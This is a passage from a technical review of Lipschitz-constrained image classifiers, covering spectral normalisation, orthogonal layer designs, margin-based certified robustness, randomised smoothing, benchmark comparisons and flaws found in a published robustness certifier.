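loss + (λ/2) · (σ(W₁)² + … + σ(W_K)²),

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix. The penalty's derivative for one layer is λσuvᵀ, where u and v are the output and input directions of the largest stretch, both of which power iteration supplies. For the example matrix, σuvᵀ has the rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). Subtracting a tenth of it lowers the larger singular value from 6.71 to 6.04 and leaves the smaller one at 2.24. Weight decay, the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights, would shrink both by a tenth. Yoshida and Miyato argued that shrinking every direction in this way can cost the network useful information about its input.

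Their evidence is about accuracy on new images, not resistance to attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, a DenseNet trained on batches of 4,096 images reached 69.7% accuracy with the spectral penalty, 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% with neither. With batches of 64, weight decay did better, reaching 71.8% against 70.9% for the spectral penalty. The penalty also sets no target for the norms, so each one settles where the loss and the penalty balance.

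Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, set each layer's spectral norm to 1 directly by using W/σ(W) in place of W in every forward pass. In the example, W/σ(W) has the rows (0.447, 0) and (0.596, 0.745), and its singular values are 1 and 0.33. Gradient descent still updates the stored matrix W and differentiates through the division. If every layer has spectral norm 1 and the activation functions do not magnify differences, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

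Miyato and colleagues devised spectral normalisation for the discriminator of a generative adversarial network, where the usual alternative was a gradient penalty at points between real and generated images. Those points move as the generator learns, and Miyato and colleagues found that a high learning rate could make training with the penalty unstable. They also compared their method with weight normalisation, which rescales each row of W to length 1. This does not cap the spectral norm at 1, because d identical rows of length 1 have a spectral norm of √d. A layer can therefore become more sensitive by pointing all its rows the same way, which leaves the discriminator with few features. In their experiments, spectral normalisation gave better images than either alternative when they used no other regulariser.

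Gouk and colleagues let training update the weights as usual and then correct any matrix whose norm has grown too large:

W ← W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ).

Each layer's Lipschitz constant is at most λ, so a network of K such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most λ^K. With λ = 10 the example matrix is unchanged, and with λ = 2 every entry shrinks to 30% of its original value. Unlike spectral normalisation, this projection allows a layer to stay below the cap. It also works for other norms. For ℓ1, the matrix norm is the largest column sum of absolute values, which is 7 in the example, and for ℓ∞ it is the largest row sum of absolute values, which is 9. Both can be computed exactly without iteration.

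On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 version raised the accuracy of a VGG-19 network from 88.4% to 89.0%. With batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations and then applies a learned scale, the gain was larger, from 90.5% to 93.3%. Gouk and colleagues had to cap the learned scales too, since a large scale magnifies differences just as a large weight does. They also trained networks on samples of the one-dimensional function sin(x) + 0.2·cos(19x), a broad wave with a small, steep ripple on top. Across a range of moderate caps, the networks learned the wave but not the ripple. With a cap of 1, they failed to learn even the wave, although its slope never exceeds 1.

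Gouk and colleagues criticised the spectral penalty because it sums the layers' squared spectral norms, while the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the norms. Layers with norms 4 and 1 have the same product as layers with norms 2 and 2, but the sums of squares are 17 and 8. The objection is fair, but the penalty can still limit the bound, because a small enough sum of squares makes the product small too.

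### The norm of a convolution

The kernel of a convolutional layer is a block of weights with two spatial dimensions, input channels and output channels. To find a spectral norm, Yoshida and Miyato flattened this block into a matrix with one row per output channel, as did Miyato and colleagues. The largest singular value of that matrix is not the spectral norm of the layer, because it only measures how strongly the output at one position responds to one patch of the input. Neighbouring patches overlap, so one change to the input can affect many output positions together.

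The norm of the flattened kernel is never larger than the convolution's true norm, but for a k×k kernel it can be too small by a factor of up to k. The one-dimensional kernel (1, 1, 1), for example, flattens to a single row of length √3, or about 1.73. If every entry of a long signal is 1, however, every output away from the ends is 3, so the layer stretches the signal about threefold. For a 3×3 kernel of ones, the flattened norm is 3 and the true stretch is about 9. Five layers of 3×3 convolutions normalised by the flattened norm could therefore still have a combined bound of 3⁵ = 243 instead of 1.

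For a convolutional layer with a 32×32 input and 64 channels, the correct matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or 4.3 billion entries. Gouk and colleagues avoid building it. Running the convolution multiplies a vector by this matrix, and the backward pass multiplies by its transpose, so power iteration can alternate between the two. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass for a single vector and accounts for how the layer treats the input's edges.

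*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) gives an exact method for computing all the singular values of a convolution that wraps around from one edge of the image to the other. A Fourier transform splits such a convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency. In the example above there are 1,024 frequencies, each with a 64×64 matrix, and the singular values of the layer are those of all the small matrices together. The computation takes two lines of code. Convolutions usually pad the image with zeros instead, and for them the result is an approximation.

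Sedghi and colleagues used the result to clip the layers of a 32-layer residual network, reducing every singular value above a chosen limit to that limit. The layers' norms had been between 2.5 and 2.8. Clipping them to 0.5 every 100 training steps lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 6.2% to 5.3%, but clipping to 0.1 raised it to 6.7%. Clipping the flattened kernel reached the same best accuracy, so its norm, though not the layer's true norm, seems good enough for regularisation but not for a guarantee. Sedghi and colleagues' method does not give a strict guarantee either, because it spreads the kernel over the whole image, and cutting the kernel back to its original size can push the norm above the limit again.

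### Why all the singular values should be 1

Dividing by the spectral norm brings the largest singular value to 1 and leaves the others below it. In the example, the smaller one becomes a third. If ten layers in a row each shrink a signal to a third, it ends up about 59,000 times smaller, and so does the gradient passing back through them during training. An orthogonal matrix W, for which WᵀW is the identity matrix, avoids this. The squared length of Wx is xᵀWᵀWx, which equals xᵀx, so W preserves every length and distance. A matrix with more columns than rows cannot preserve every length, but if its rows are orthonormal it never lengthens a vector, as Luo and colleagues prove in their review.

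Miyato and colleagues doubted that setting every singular value to 1 is desirable, because it destroys the information the singular values held about which directions matter, while spectral normalisation keeps their proportions. Their objection has some force for the discriminator used to train an image generator. But fading signals are the more serious problem in a deep network that has to keep its Lipschitz constant at 1 and still separate its classes, and most work on 1-Lipschitz classifiers has moved to layers that are orthogonal or close to it. There are three ways to obtain such layers.

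### A penalty on the distance from orthogonality

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, penalised (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only when W is orthogonal. Minimising it fully at every training step would cost too much, so after each ordinary update they took one small step down the penalty:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The step leaves the directions of W unchanged and moves each singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), which raises values below 1 and lowers those slightly above it. The CIFAR-10 experiments used β = 0.0003, which lowers a singular value of 1.1 by only 0.00007 per step. The singular values of the trained networks clustered tightly around 1, but the method does not force them to stay at or below 1, so it gives no strict bound. Brau and colleagues note that repeating the step with β = ½ is Björck orthogonalisation, a classical algorithm that converges to an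 exactly orthogonal matrix. Starting from the normalised example matrix, five of these steps raise the smaller singular value from 0.333 to 0.481, 0.666, 0.852, 0.969 and 0.999.

For convolutions, Cisse and colleagues made the rows of the flattened kernel orthonormal and divided the output by the square root of the number of patches that share each input value. The division allows for the worst case of overlap, so it shrinks the signal unnecessarily when a kernel does not need the correction. They also changed the residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Even if the block is 1-Lipschitz, the sum can double a difference between two inputs, and twenty such blocks in a row could multiply it by about a million. Parseval networks instead take a weighted average of the block's input and output, with learned weights that add up to 1.

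Under attack by the fast gradient sign method, with perturbations whose norm was about 1% of the image's, a Parseval network classified 55.4% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 44.6% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the Parseval network scored 81.8% and the ordinary one 76.6%. With perturbations of about 2%, the Parseval network's advantage on CIFAR-10 shrank to about two points (69.1% against 67.2%), while an ordinary network with adversarial training reached 84.9%. All these figures probably overstate the networks' robustness, because a one-step attack is weak by later standards. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) left Parseval networks out of the tests in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* because, as they explain in the *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* (2024), the method constrains the layers only during training and does not guarantee that the result is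 1-Lipschitz.

### Parameterisations that cannot leave the allowed set

A parameterisation stores an unrestricted matrix and passes it through a fixed formula whose output always satisfies the layer's constraint. Gradient descent updates the stored matrix by differentiating through the formula. Spectral normalisation is the simplest example, and other parameterisations use different formulas.

Prach and Lampert (2022) introduce almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*. An AOL layer divides each column of a stored matrix P by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of PᵀP. For the example matrix, PᵀP has the rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), so both sums are 45 and the method divides both columns by √45, or 6.708. Here this equals the true spectral norm, and finding it takes no iteration. For larger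 matrices the sums can overshoot, which leaves the rescaled matrix with a norm below 1. The norm can never exceed 1, because dividing each row of PᵀP by its sum gives a matrix whose rows have absolute values adding up to 1, and no eigenvalue of such a matrix exceeds 1. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the rescaled P. When the columns of P are at right angles, PᵀP has no nonzero entries off the diagonal and the rescaled matrix is orthogonal. The learned matrices in Prach and Lampert's networks came close to being orthogonal.

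**Cayley transform.** Let A = θ − θᵀ for a stored matrix θ, so that transposing A flips its sign. Then

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

is orthogonal. If θ is the example matrix, A has the rows (0, −4) and (4, 0), and Q has the rows (−15/17, 8/17) and (−8/17, −15/17). Each row has length 1, since 15² + 8² = 17². Luo and colleagues mention a gap: the formula never produces an orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue, such as a mirror reflection.

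The **matrix exponential** I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … is also orthogonal when A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), because its transpose is the exponential of −A, which is its inverse. Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi's skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) computes the series with repeated convolutions instead of matrix products, keeping 5 terms in training and 12 at inference. They first rescale the kernel so that its norm is at most 1, which keeps the truncation error below about 1% in training and around a few billionths at inference.

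**Orthogonalising the stored matrix.** Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) uses ten rounds of Newton's method to compute V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) from a stored matrix V. Block orthogonal convolution parameterisation (BCOP) runs Björck's algorithm on several small matrices and combines the results into one kernel whose convolution is orthogonal.

Cayley and LOT layers take the Fourier transform of a convolution and make the small matrix at every frequency orthogonal, which makes the whole wrap-around convolution orthogonal. The resulting kernel would be as large as the image, so these layers carry out the convolution in the frequency domain, even after training.

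**Residual layers.** *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) proposes the convex potential layer (CPL), which has the activation function built in:

x ↦ x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

Consider the layer x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b). For two inputs x and x′, the ReLU multiplies each entry of W(x − x′) by some number between 0 and 1. If D is the diagonal matrix of those numbers, the layer's outputs differ by (I − (2/‖W‖²)·WᵀDW)(x − x′). The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the matrix in brackets lie between −1 and 1, and the layer cannot magnify any difference. It therefore has the benefit of a residual connection without doubling the bound. Power iteration only estimates ‖W‖, however, and the bound can fail if the estimate is too low. The SLL layer of *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the estimate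 with the AOL rescaling, which guarantees the bound.

### Moving along the set of orthogonal matrices

The third approach starts with an orthogonal matrix and changes the optimiser so that every update produces another orthogonal matrix. An ordinary gradient step generally breaks this property. For example, if W is the identity and the gradient G has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), a step of size 0.1 gives a matrix with rows (0.7, 0) and (−0.4, 0.5), which is not orthogonal.

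1. Remove the part of the gradient that points off the set: g = G − W·sym(WᵀG), where sym(B) is the average of B and its transpose. Here g has the rows (0, −2) and (2, 0).
2. Follow a curve inside the set: W ← W·exp(−αWᵀg), where α is the step size. With α = 0.1 the new matrix has the rows (0.980, 0.199) and (−0.199, 0.980), which is a rotation by 0.2 radians.

The matrix stays orthogonal up to rounding error, and the network itself needs no more computation than an ordinary one. Brau and colleagues know of no update that preserves orthogonality by acting directly on a convolution kernel, and whether one exists is an open question. LipNeXt avoids the problem by combining orthogonal matrices with shifts of the image.

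The table sets out how far each bound can be trusted and what it costs.

| Method | Does the bound hold exactly? | Extra work | Convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parseval penalty | No, the singular values only stay near 1 | One small matrix update per step | Yes, with a loose correction |
| AOL | Yes | Convolving the kernel with itself, in training only | Yes |
| BCOP | Up to the convergence of Björck's algorithm | Many matrix products, in training only | Yes |
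| Cayley | Yes | One matrix inverse per frequency in training, Fourier transforms always | Yes, with wrap-around |
| LOT | Up to the convergence of Newton's method | Many matrix products per frequency in training, Fourier transforms always | Yes, with wrap-around |
| SOC | Up to the cut-off of the series | Several convolutions instead of one, always | Yes |
| CPL | As far as the norm estimate is right | Two convolutions instead of one, always | Yes |
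| SLL | Yes | As for CPL, plus the AOL rescaling in training | Yes |
| Updates along the orthogonal set | Yes, up to rounding | Two more computations per update | Not directly |

### The layers compared

Published results for these layers came from networks of very different sizes and training times, which made the layers hard to compare. Prach and colleagues compared seven of them using the same architecture, loss function and optimiser, at four network sizes from about 1.5 to 100 million parameters. Each network trained for 24 hours on a single A100 graphics card. Because they fixed the training time instead of the number of epochs, slower layers trained for fewer epochs. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination with 16 trial runs.

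They measured certified accuracy for input changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 36/255, or about 0.14. The table gives each layer's best result across the network sizes. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64×64 images, and Imagenette has 10 easily distinguished classes of larger photographs. The epochs column shows how many passes a network of about 25 million parameters makes through the CIFAR training set in two hours.

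| Layer | Epochs in 2 hours | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 201 | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| CPL | 522 | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | 11 | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | not tested |
| SLL | 353 | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| AOL | 367 | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | 94 | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | 70 | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

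SOC performed best on both CIFAR datasets, LOT on Tiny ImageNet and CPL on Imagenette. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because it came close to the best results while using little more computing resources than an ordinary convolution. They suggest SOC where time and memory are plentiful, and AOL or BCOP where inference speed matters most, since those two become ordinary convolutions after training. LOT needed so much memory that its largest network did not fit on an 80 GB GPU. CPL is sensitive to weight initialisation, and one of its CIFAR-100 networks failed with numerical errors.

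Prach and colleagues suggest that the ranking depends on how the layers are initialised. CPL, SLL and SOC contain a path that passes the input straight through, and AOL and LOT can start out as the identity, while BCOP and Cayley did neither in these tests. When layers start from random rotations, the activation function probably loses some of the signal. This explanation fits most of the table, although SLL has a pass-through path and did no better than AOL on three of the four datasets. Speed alone does not explain the ranking, because LOT completed very few epochs and still did well. Exact orthogonality does not explain it either, because CPL, which can shrink signals, beat Cayley and BCOP, which preserve them.

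They also checked whether the layers were really 1-Lipschitz. Such layers cannot increase the spread of a batch of activations around its mean. With the published code for another method, ECO, the spread did grow from one layer to the next, and power iteration showed that individual layers did not have norm 1, so they excluded ECO.

The choice of layer affects results less than additional training data can. The technical appendix lists published CIFAR-10 results at the same attack size. The best result without additional images is 67.0%, from a SOC network with 21 million parameters, while versions of CPL and SLL with 236 million parameters reached only 64.4% and 65.8%. Three networks trained with additional images generated by a diffusion model reached 69.1%, 70.1% and 78.1% with at most 49 million parameters. These networks also differ in architecture, so the improvement cannot all be attributed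 to the data. But Prach (2025), in *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks*, also found that the amount of training data largely determines how well current methods perform.

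## How does a Lipschitz bound certify a prediction?

If a small change to the input can move a network's scores only slightly, the highest-scoring class stays highest when its lead is large enough. Given the Lipschitz bound, certifying a prediction takes one forward pass, a subtraction and a division per image.

### From margin to radius

Let f(x) be the vector of class scores, and let L be an upper bound on the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of f. Suppose the network correctly classifies x as class y. The margin M is the score of y minus the highest other score.

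1. An input change δ moves the score vector by some vector v, whose length is at most L·‖δ‖.
2. The gap between class y and any other class j changes by v_y − v_j. This is the dot product of v with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gap shrinks by at most √2·‖v‖.
3. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖, and class y stays ahead of every other class as long as

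‖δ‖ < M / (√2·L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and built a training method on it.

The √2 appears because two scores can move at once. If only the top score falls, by r, the gap shrinks by r. If the top score falls by r/√2 and the runner-up rises by r/√2, the score vector still moves a distance r, but the gap shrinks by √2·r, the most possible for a move of that length. If we measure both inputs and scores in ℓ∞, the factor is 2, because every score can then move by the full L·‖δ‖.

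Suppose the two highest scores are 4.0 and 2.6, so the margin is 1.4. With L = 1 the certified radius is 1.4/1.414, or 0.99. The smallest change in the scores that produces a tie lowers the 4.0 by 0.7 and raises the 2.6 by 0.7, which leaves both at 3.3, and its length is √(0.49 + 0.49) = 0.99. With L = 10 the radius is only 0.099. Researchers usually report results at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. On this image, the network with L = 1 is certified at all three radii and the network with L = 10 at none. Multiplying all the scores by 10, which can make a loss gradient vanish, leaves the certified radius unchanged.

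Tsuzuku and colleagues also gave a version that bounds each pair of classes separately. Suppose the network before the last layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_sub, and the last layer computes each class's score with its own row of weights w. The gap between the scores of classes y and j then has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_sub·‖w_y − w_j‖. If L_sub = 1 and the rows are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their difference has length 0.63, so a margin of 1.4 gives a certified radius of 2.2. The general formula uses the last layer's spectral norm, 1.34, and gives a radius of only 0.74.

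A wrong answer can also be certified. If the photograph shows a cat but the scores are 4.0 for "dog" and 2.6 for "cat", the same calculation proves that the network will keep answering "dog" for every change shorter than 0.99. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require the true answer at prediction time, which no current method has. A certificate on a new image therefore shows only that the answer is stable.

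### Training for wide margins

A large certified radius requires a margin between scores that is wide relative to the Lipschitz constant L. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 that vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. Training therefore has to widen margins while L stays fixed, or widen them faster than L grows.

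Tsuzuku and colleagues' method, Lipschitz-margin training, adds √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where c is the radius the user wants. With c = 0.5 and L = 1, the runner-up's score rises from 2.6 to 3.31, still below the correct class's 4.0. With L = 10 it rises to 9.67, so the loss is as large as if the image were badly misclassified. The method estimates L from the weights by power iteration and differentiates through the estimate, so each update can reduce the loss by widening the gap or by lowering L. The extra computation is about the same as adding one image to each batch. If c is very large, the best network is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but useless because it gives every image the same scores.

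Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the certificate into a network called GloRo as an extra output class, "abstain". In its simplest form, the abstain score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, where ε is the radius to certify. In the example with L = 1, the abstain score for ε = 0.5 is 3.31, which is below the top class's score of 4.0, so the network's prediction is certified. For ε = 1 the abstain score is 4.01, so the network abstains. Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and "abstain" is never the correct label, so the loss penalises both wrong answers and answers the network cannot certify.

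GloRo uses a single global L for every image. A local constant is never larger, so for a given network it can certify more images. But Leino and colleagues proved that if local constants certify some finite set of images, another function classifies those images the same way and has a global constant that certifies all of them. The proof constructs a score that grows steadily with distance from the decision boundary. It does not show that gradient descent finds such a function.

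Not every image can have a wide margin. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, based their loss on this limit. Using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random labels, they showed that a small L puts a floor under how far training can reduce the average margin loss. An earlier loss had simply rewarded larger margins on every image, which in their view wastes the network's limited capacity on images that are already safe. Their logit-annealing loss is

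−T · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the predicted probability of the correct class after subtracting a fixed offset from its score and dividing all scores by a temperature T. The factor (1 − p)^β removes most of the pressure once an image is comfortable. With β = 2, for example, it is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0025 at p = 0.95.

On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.284 with logit annealing, 0.275 with the margin-rewarding loss and 0.258 with plain cross-entropy. On ImageNet, switching to logit annealing with nothing else changed raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6% at 36/255, and from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255. On CIFAR-10, logit annealing lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7% for a medium-sized network and from 43.0% to 42.5% for a large one. This drop is predictable because logit annealing doesn't push safe images further from the boundary.

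### BRONet and LipNeXt

Lai and colleagues used this loss to train BRONet, which has a new kind of orthogonal layer. From a stored matrix V with more rows than columns, the layer computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged, so it preserves all lengths. If V is the single column (1, 1), W has the rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). The formula needs no iteration, and the matrix inverse is quick to compute when V is narrow. One layer can produce only reflections of this kind, but a stack of these layers performed as well as other orthogonal layers in their tests.

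LipNeXt (Hu et al., ICLR 2026) is the largest attempt to scale up this approach. Its orthogonal weight matrices stay orthogonal because the optimiser moves them within the set of orthogonal matrices. Each block applies five steps to an image stored as a grid of positions, each with many channels.

1. Add a learned number to all the channels at each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
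2. Multiply the channels by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels one position up, another sixteenth down, another left and another right, wrapping around the edges. The rest stay put.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix, and add a constant vector.
5. Replace three quarters of the channels by their absolute values.

No step can move two inputs further apart. The network uses shifts instead of convolutions because, as Hu and colleagues proved, a convolution that handles each channel separately and wraps around the edges preserves all distances only when its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, with at most a change of sign. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels also lowered it, to 67.4%, perhaps because the network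 then loses information about position.

Each optimiser step requires a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. Large networks use small learning rates, so the update matrix A is usually small, and Hu and colleagues approximate the exponential as I + A + A²/2, adding terms when A is larger. The approximation errors accumulate, so once per epoch they replace each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. These shortcuts and 16-bit arithmetic let them train a network with 2 billion parameters on ImageNet at 17.8 minutes per epoch, using a machine with eight H100 graphics cards. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes per epoch.

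Increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% on 400 of the ImageNet classes, at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Adding depth helped less, with no gain beyond 64 layers.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives certified accuracy for ℓ2 changes up to the stated radius. "Generated images" means training included extra images made by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
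|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | No | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | No | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | Yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
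| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet | No | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported | not reported |

LipNeXt leads in every comparison, but the size of its lead on ImageNet varies. At a radius of 36/255, it is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet trained on the same data but only half a point ahead of BRONet with 2 million generated images, and LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters. Its advantage is clearer at a radius of 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of ImageNet test images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, an older network. Training for the larger radius cut LipNeXt's clean accuracy from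 57.0% to 41.0%.

Two other results complicate the ranking. A 2022 network built from almost-orthogonal layers still has the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 among networks trained without generated images, at 49.0%, although its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. LipNeXt's 55.2% on CIFAR-100 looks out of line and needs replication, because doubling the network's size added 4.0 points at 36/255 but less than one point at each larger radius.

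Adding 4 million generated images to the training data raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.7 points at a radius of 36/255 and by 12.0 points at 108/255. On CIFAR-100, 1 million generated images raised it by 8.9 points at 36/255. On ImageNet, which already has over a million real training images, 2 million generated ones added 3.1 points. Large networks overfit their margins on small datasets. Without extra data, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 45.9% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255, while the version with 256 million certified 43.3%. Each added image helps less as the training set grows, and Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

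### Proved and tested accuracy

Adversarial training gives higher robust accuracy against larger attacks, but it doesn't prove that any prediction is robust. The best empirical robust accuracy that Brau and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 is 74%, from a network trained on 300 million generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A scaling law from the same work predicts a maximum of around 90%, which would take about 10³⁰ operations to reach.

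That 74% is not comparable with LipNeXt's 81.7% because it comes from the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark, which allows ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Such a change can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about 12 times the radius of 36/255 at which LipNeXt certifies 81.7%. But the ℓ2 limit also allows some changes that the benchmark does not, such as altering one value by 36/255.

Certified and empirical accuracy are more fairly compared at the same norm and radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) certifies CIFAR-10 networks on the ℓ∞ benchmark without relying on a Lipschitz constant. It reaches 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 53.69%. At 8/255, the best adversarially trained network withstands known attacks on 74% of test images. Because the 35.84% and 74% figures come from different networks, together they do not give lower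 and upper bounds on the true robustness of either.

### Randomised smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to certifying predictions against ℓ2 changes to the input. Smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class.

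The result is secretly a Lipschitz network. Moving the input slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and since the old and new clouds overlap heavily, the vote cannot change much. To make this exact, let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets a given class, and let Φ⁻¹ be the function that converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Brau and colleagues recount the proof that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however erratic the underlying classifier is. The gap between two classes then has a constant of at most 2/σ, which gives the certified radius

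(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common classes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so it has to be estimated by sampling, and the proof needs a lower bound that holds with high confidence. Certifying a large radius takes many samples, each requiring a forward pass. If 100 noisy copies all get the same class, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.933, so the certified radius is at most 1.5σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the bound rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 3.8σ.

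Hu and colleagues report that randomised smoothing usually needs thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, so most evaluations have used 1,000 test images or fewer. They also note that its usual error rate, though below 0.1%, leaves a chance of certifying an image whose predicted class an attacker can change, which they consider unacceptable for security. A Lipschitz network needs one pass, and its guarantee has no failure probability, provided that L is a true upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

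### When the bound is wrong

The certified radius is inversely proportional to L, so underestimating L makes every certified radius too large. If the true constant in the running example is 10 and the software computes 5, it reports a radius of 0.198 when it can guarantee only 0.099. Power iteration underestimates L if it stops before converging.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in the published GloRo code.

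To avoid dividing by zero, the power iteration code added 10⁻⁹ to the length of each vector before dividing by it. When a layer's weights are small, this addition makes the estimated norm too low. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. The code then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. The best GloRo network trained without this manipulation had reached 63% certified accuracy at the same radius.

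The code certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although an input with tied scores lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to find an input with all-zero scores, and Tobler and colleagues did so for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

**Rounding.** With extremely small weights, floating-point rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant exactly 0, and the code then certified every output at every radius.

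Tobler and colleagues reported the first two to the developers as bugs; the third follows from floating-point arithmetic. They then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code never certifies an output that a change within the radius could alter. It estimates the spectral norm of a matrix W by Gram iteration, which starts with W and in each round multiplies the current matrix by its own transpose, on the left. After n rounds, the 2ⁿ-th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the spectral norm of W. For the earlier example matrix, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the estimates after zero, one and two rounds are 7.07, 6.73 and 6.7083, and the true value is 6.7082. Because every estimate is an upper bound, stopping early makes the certificates smaller but keeps them valid.

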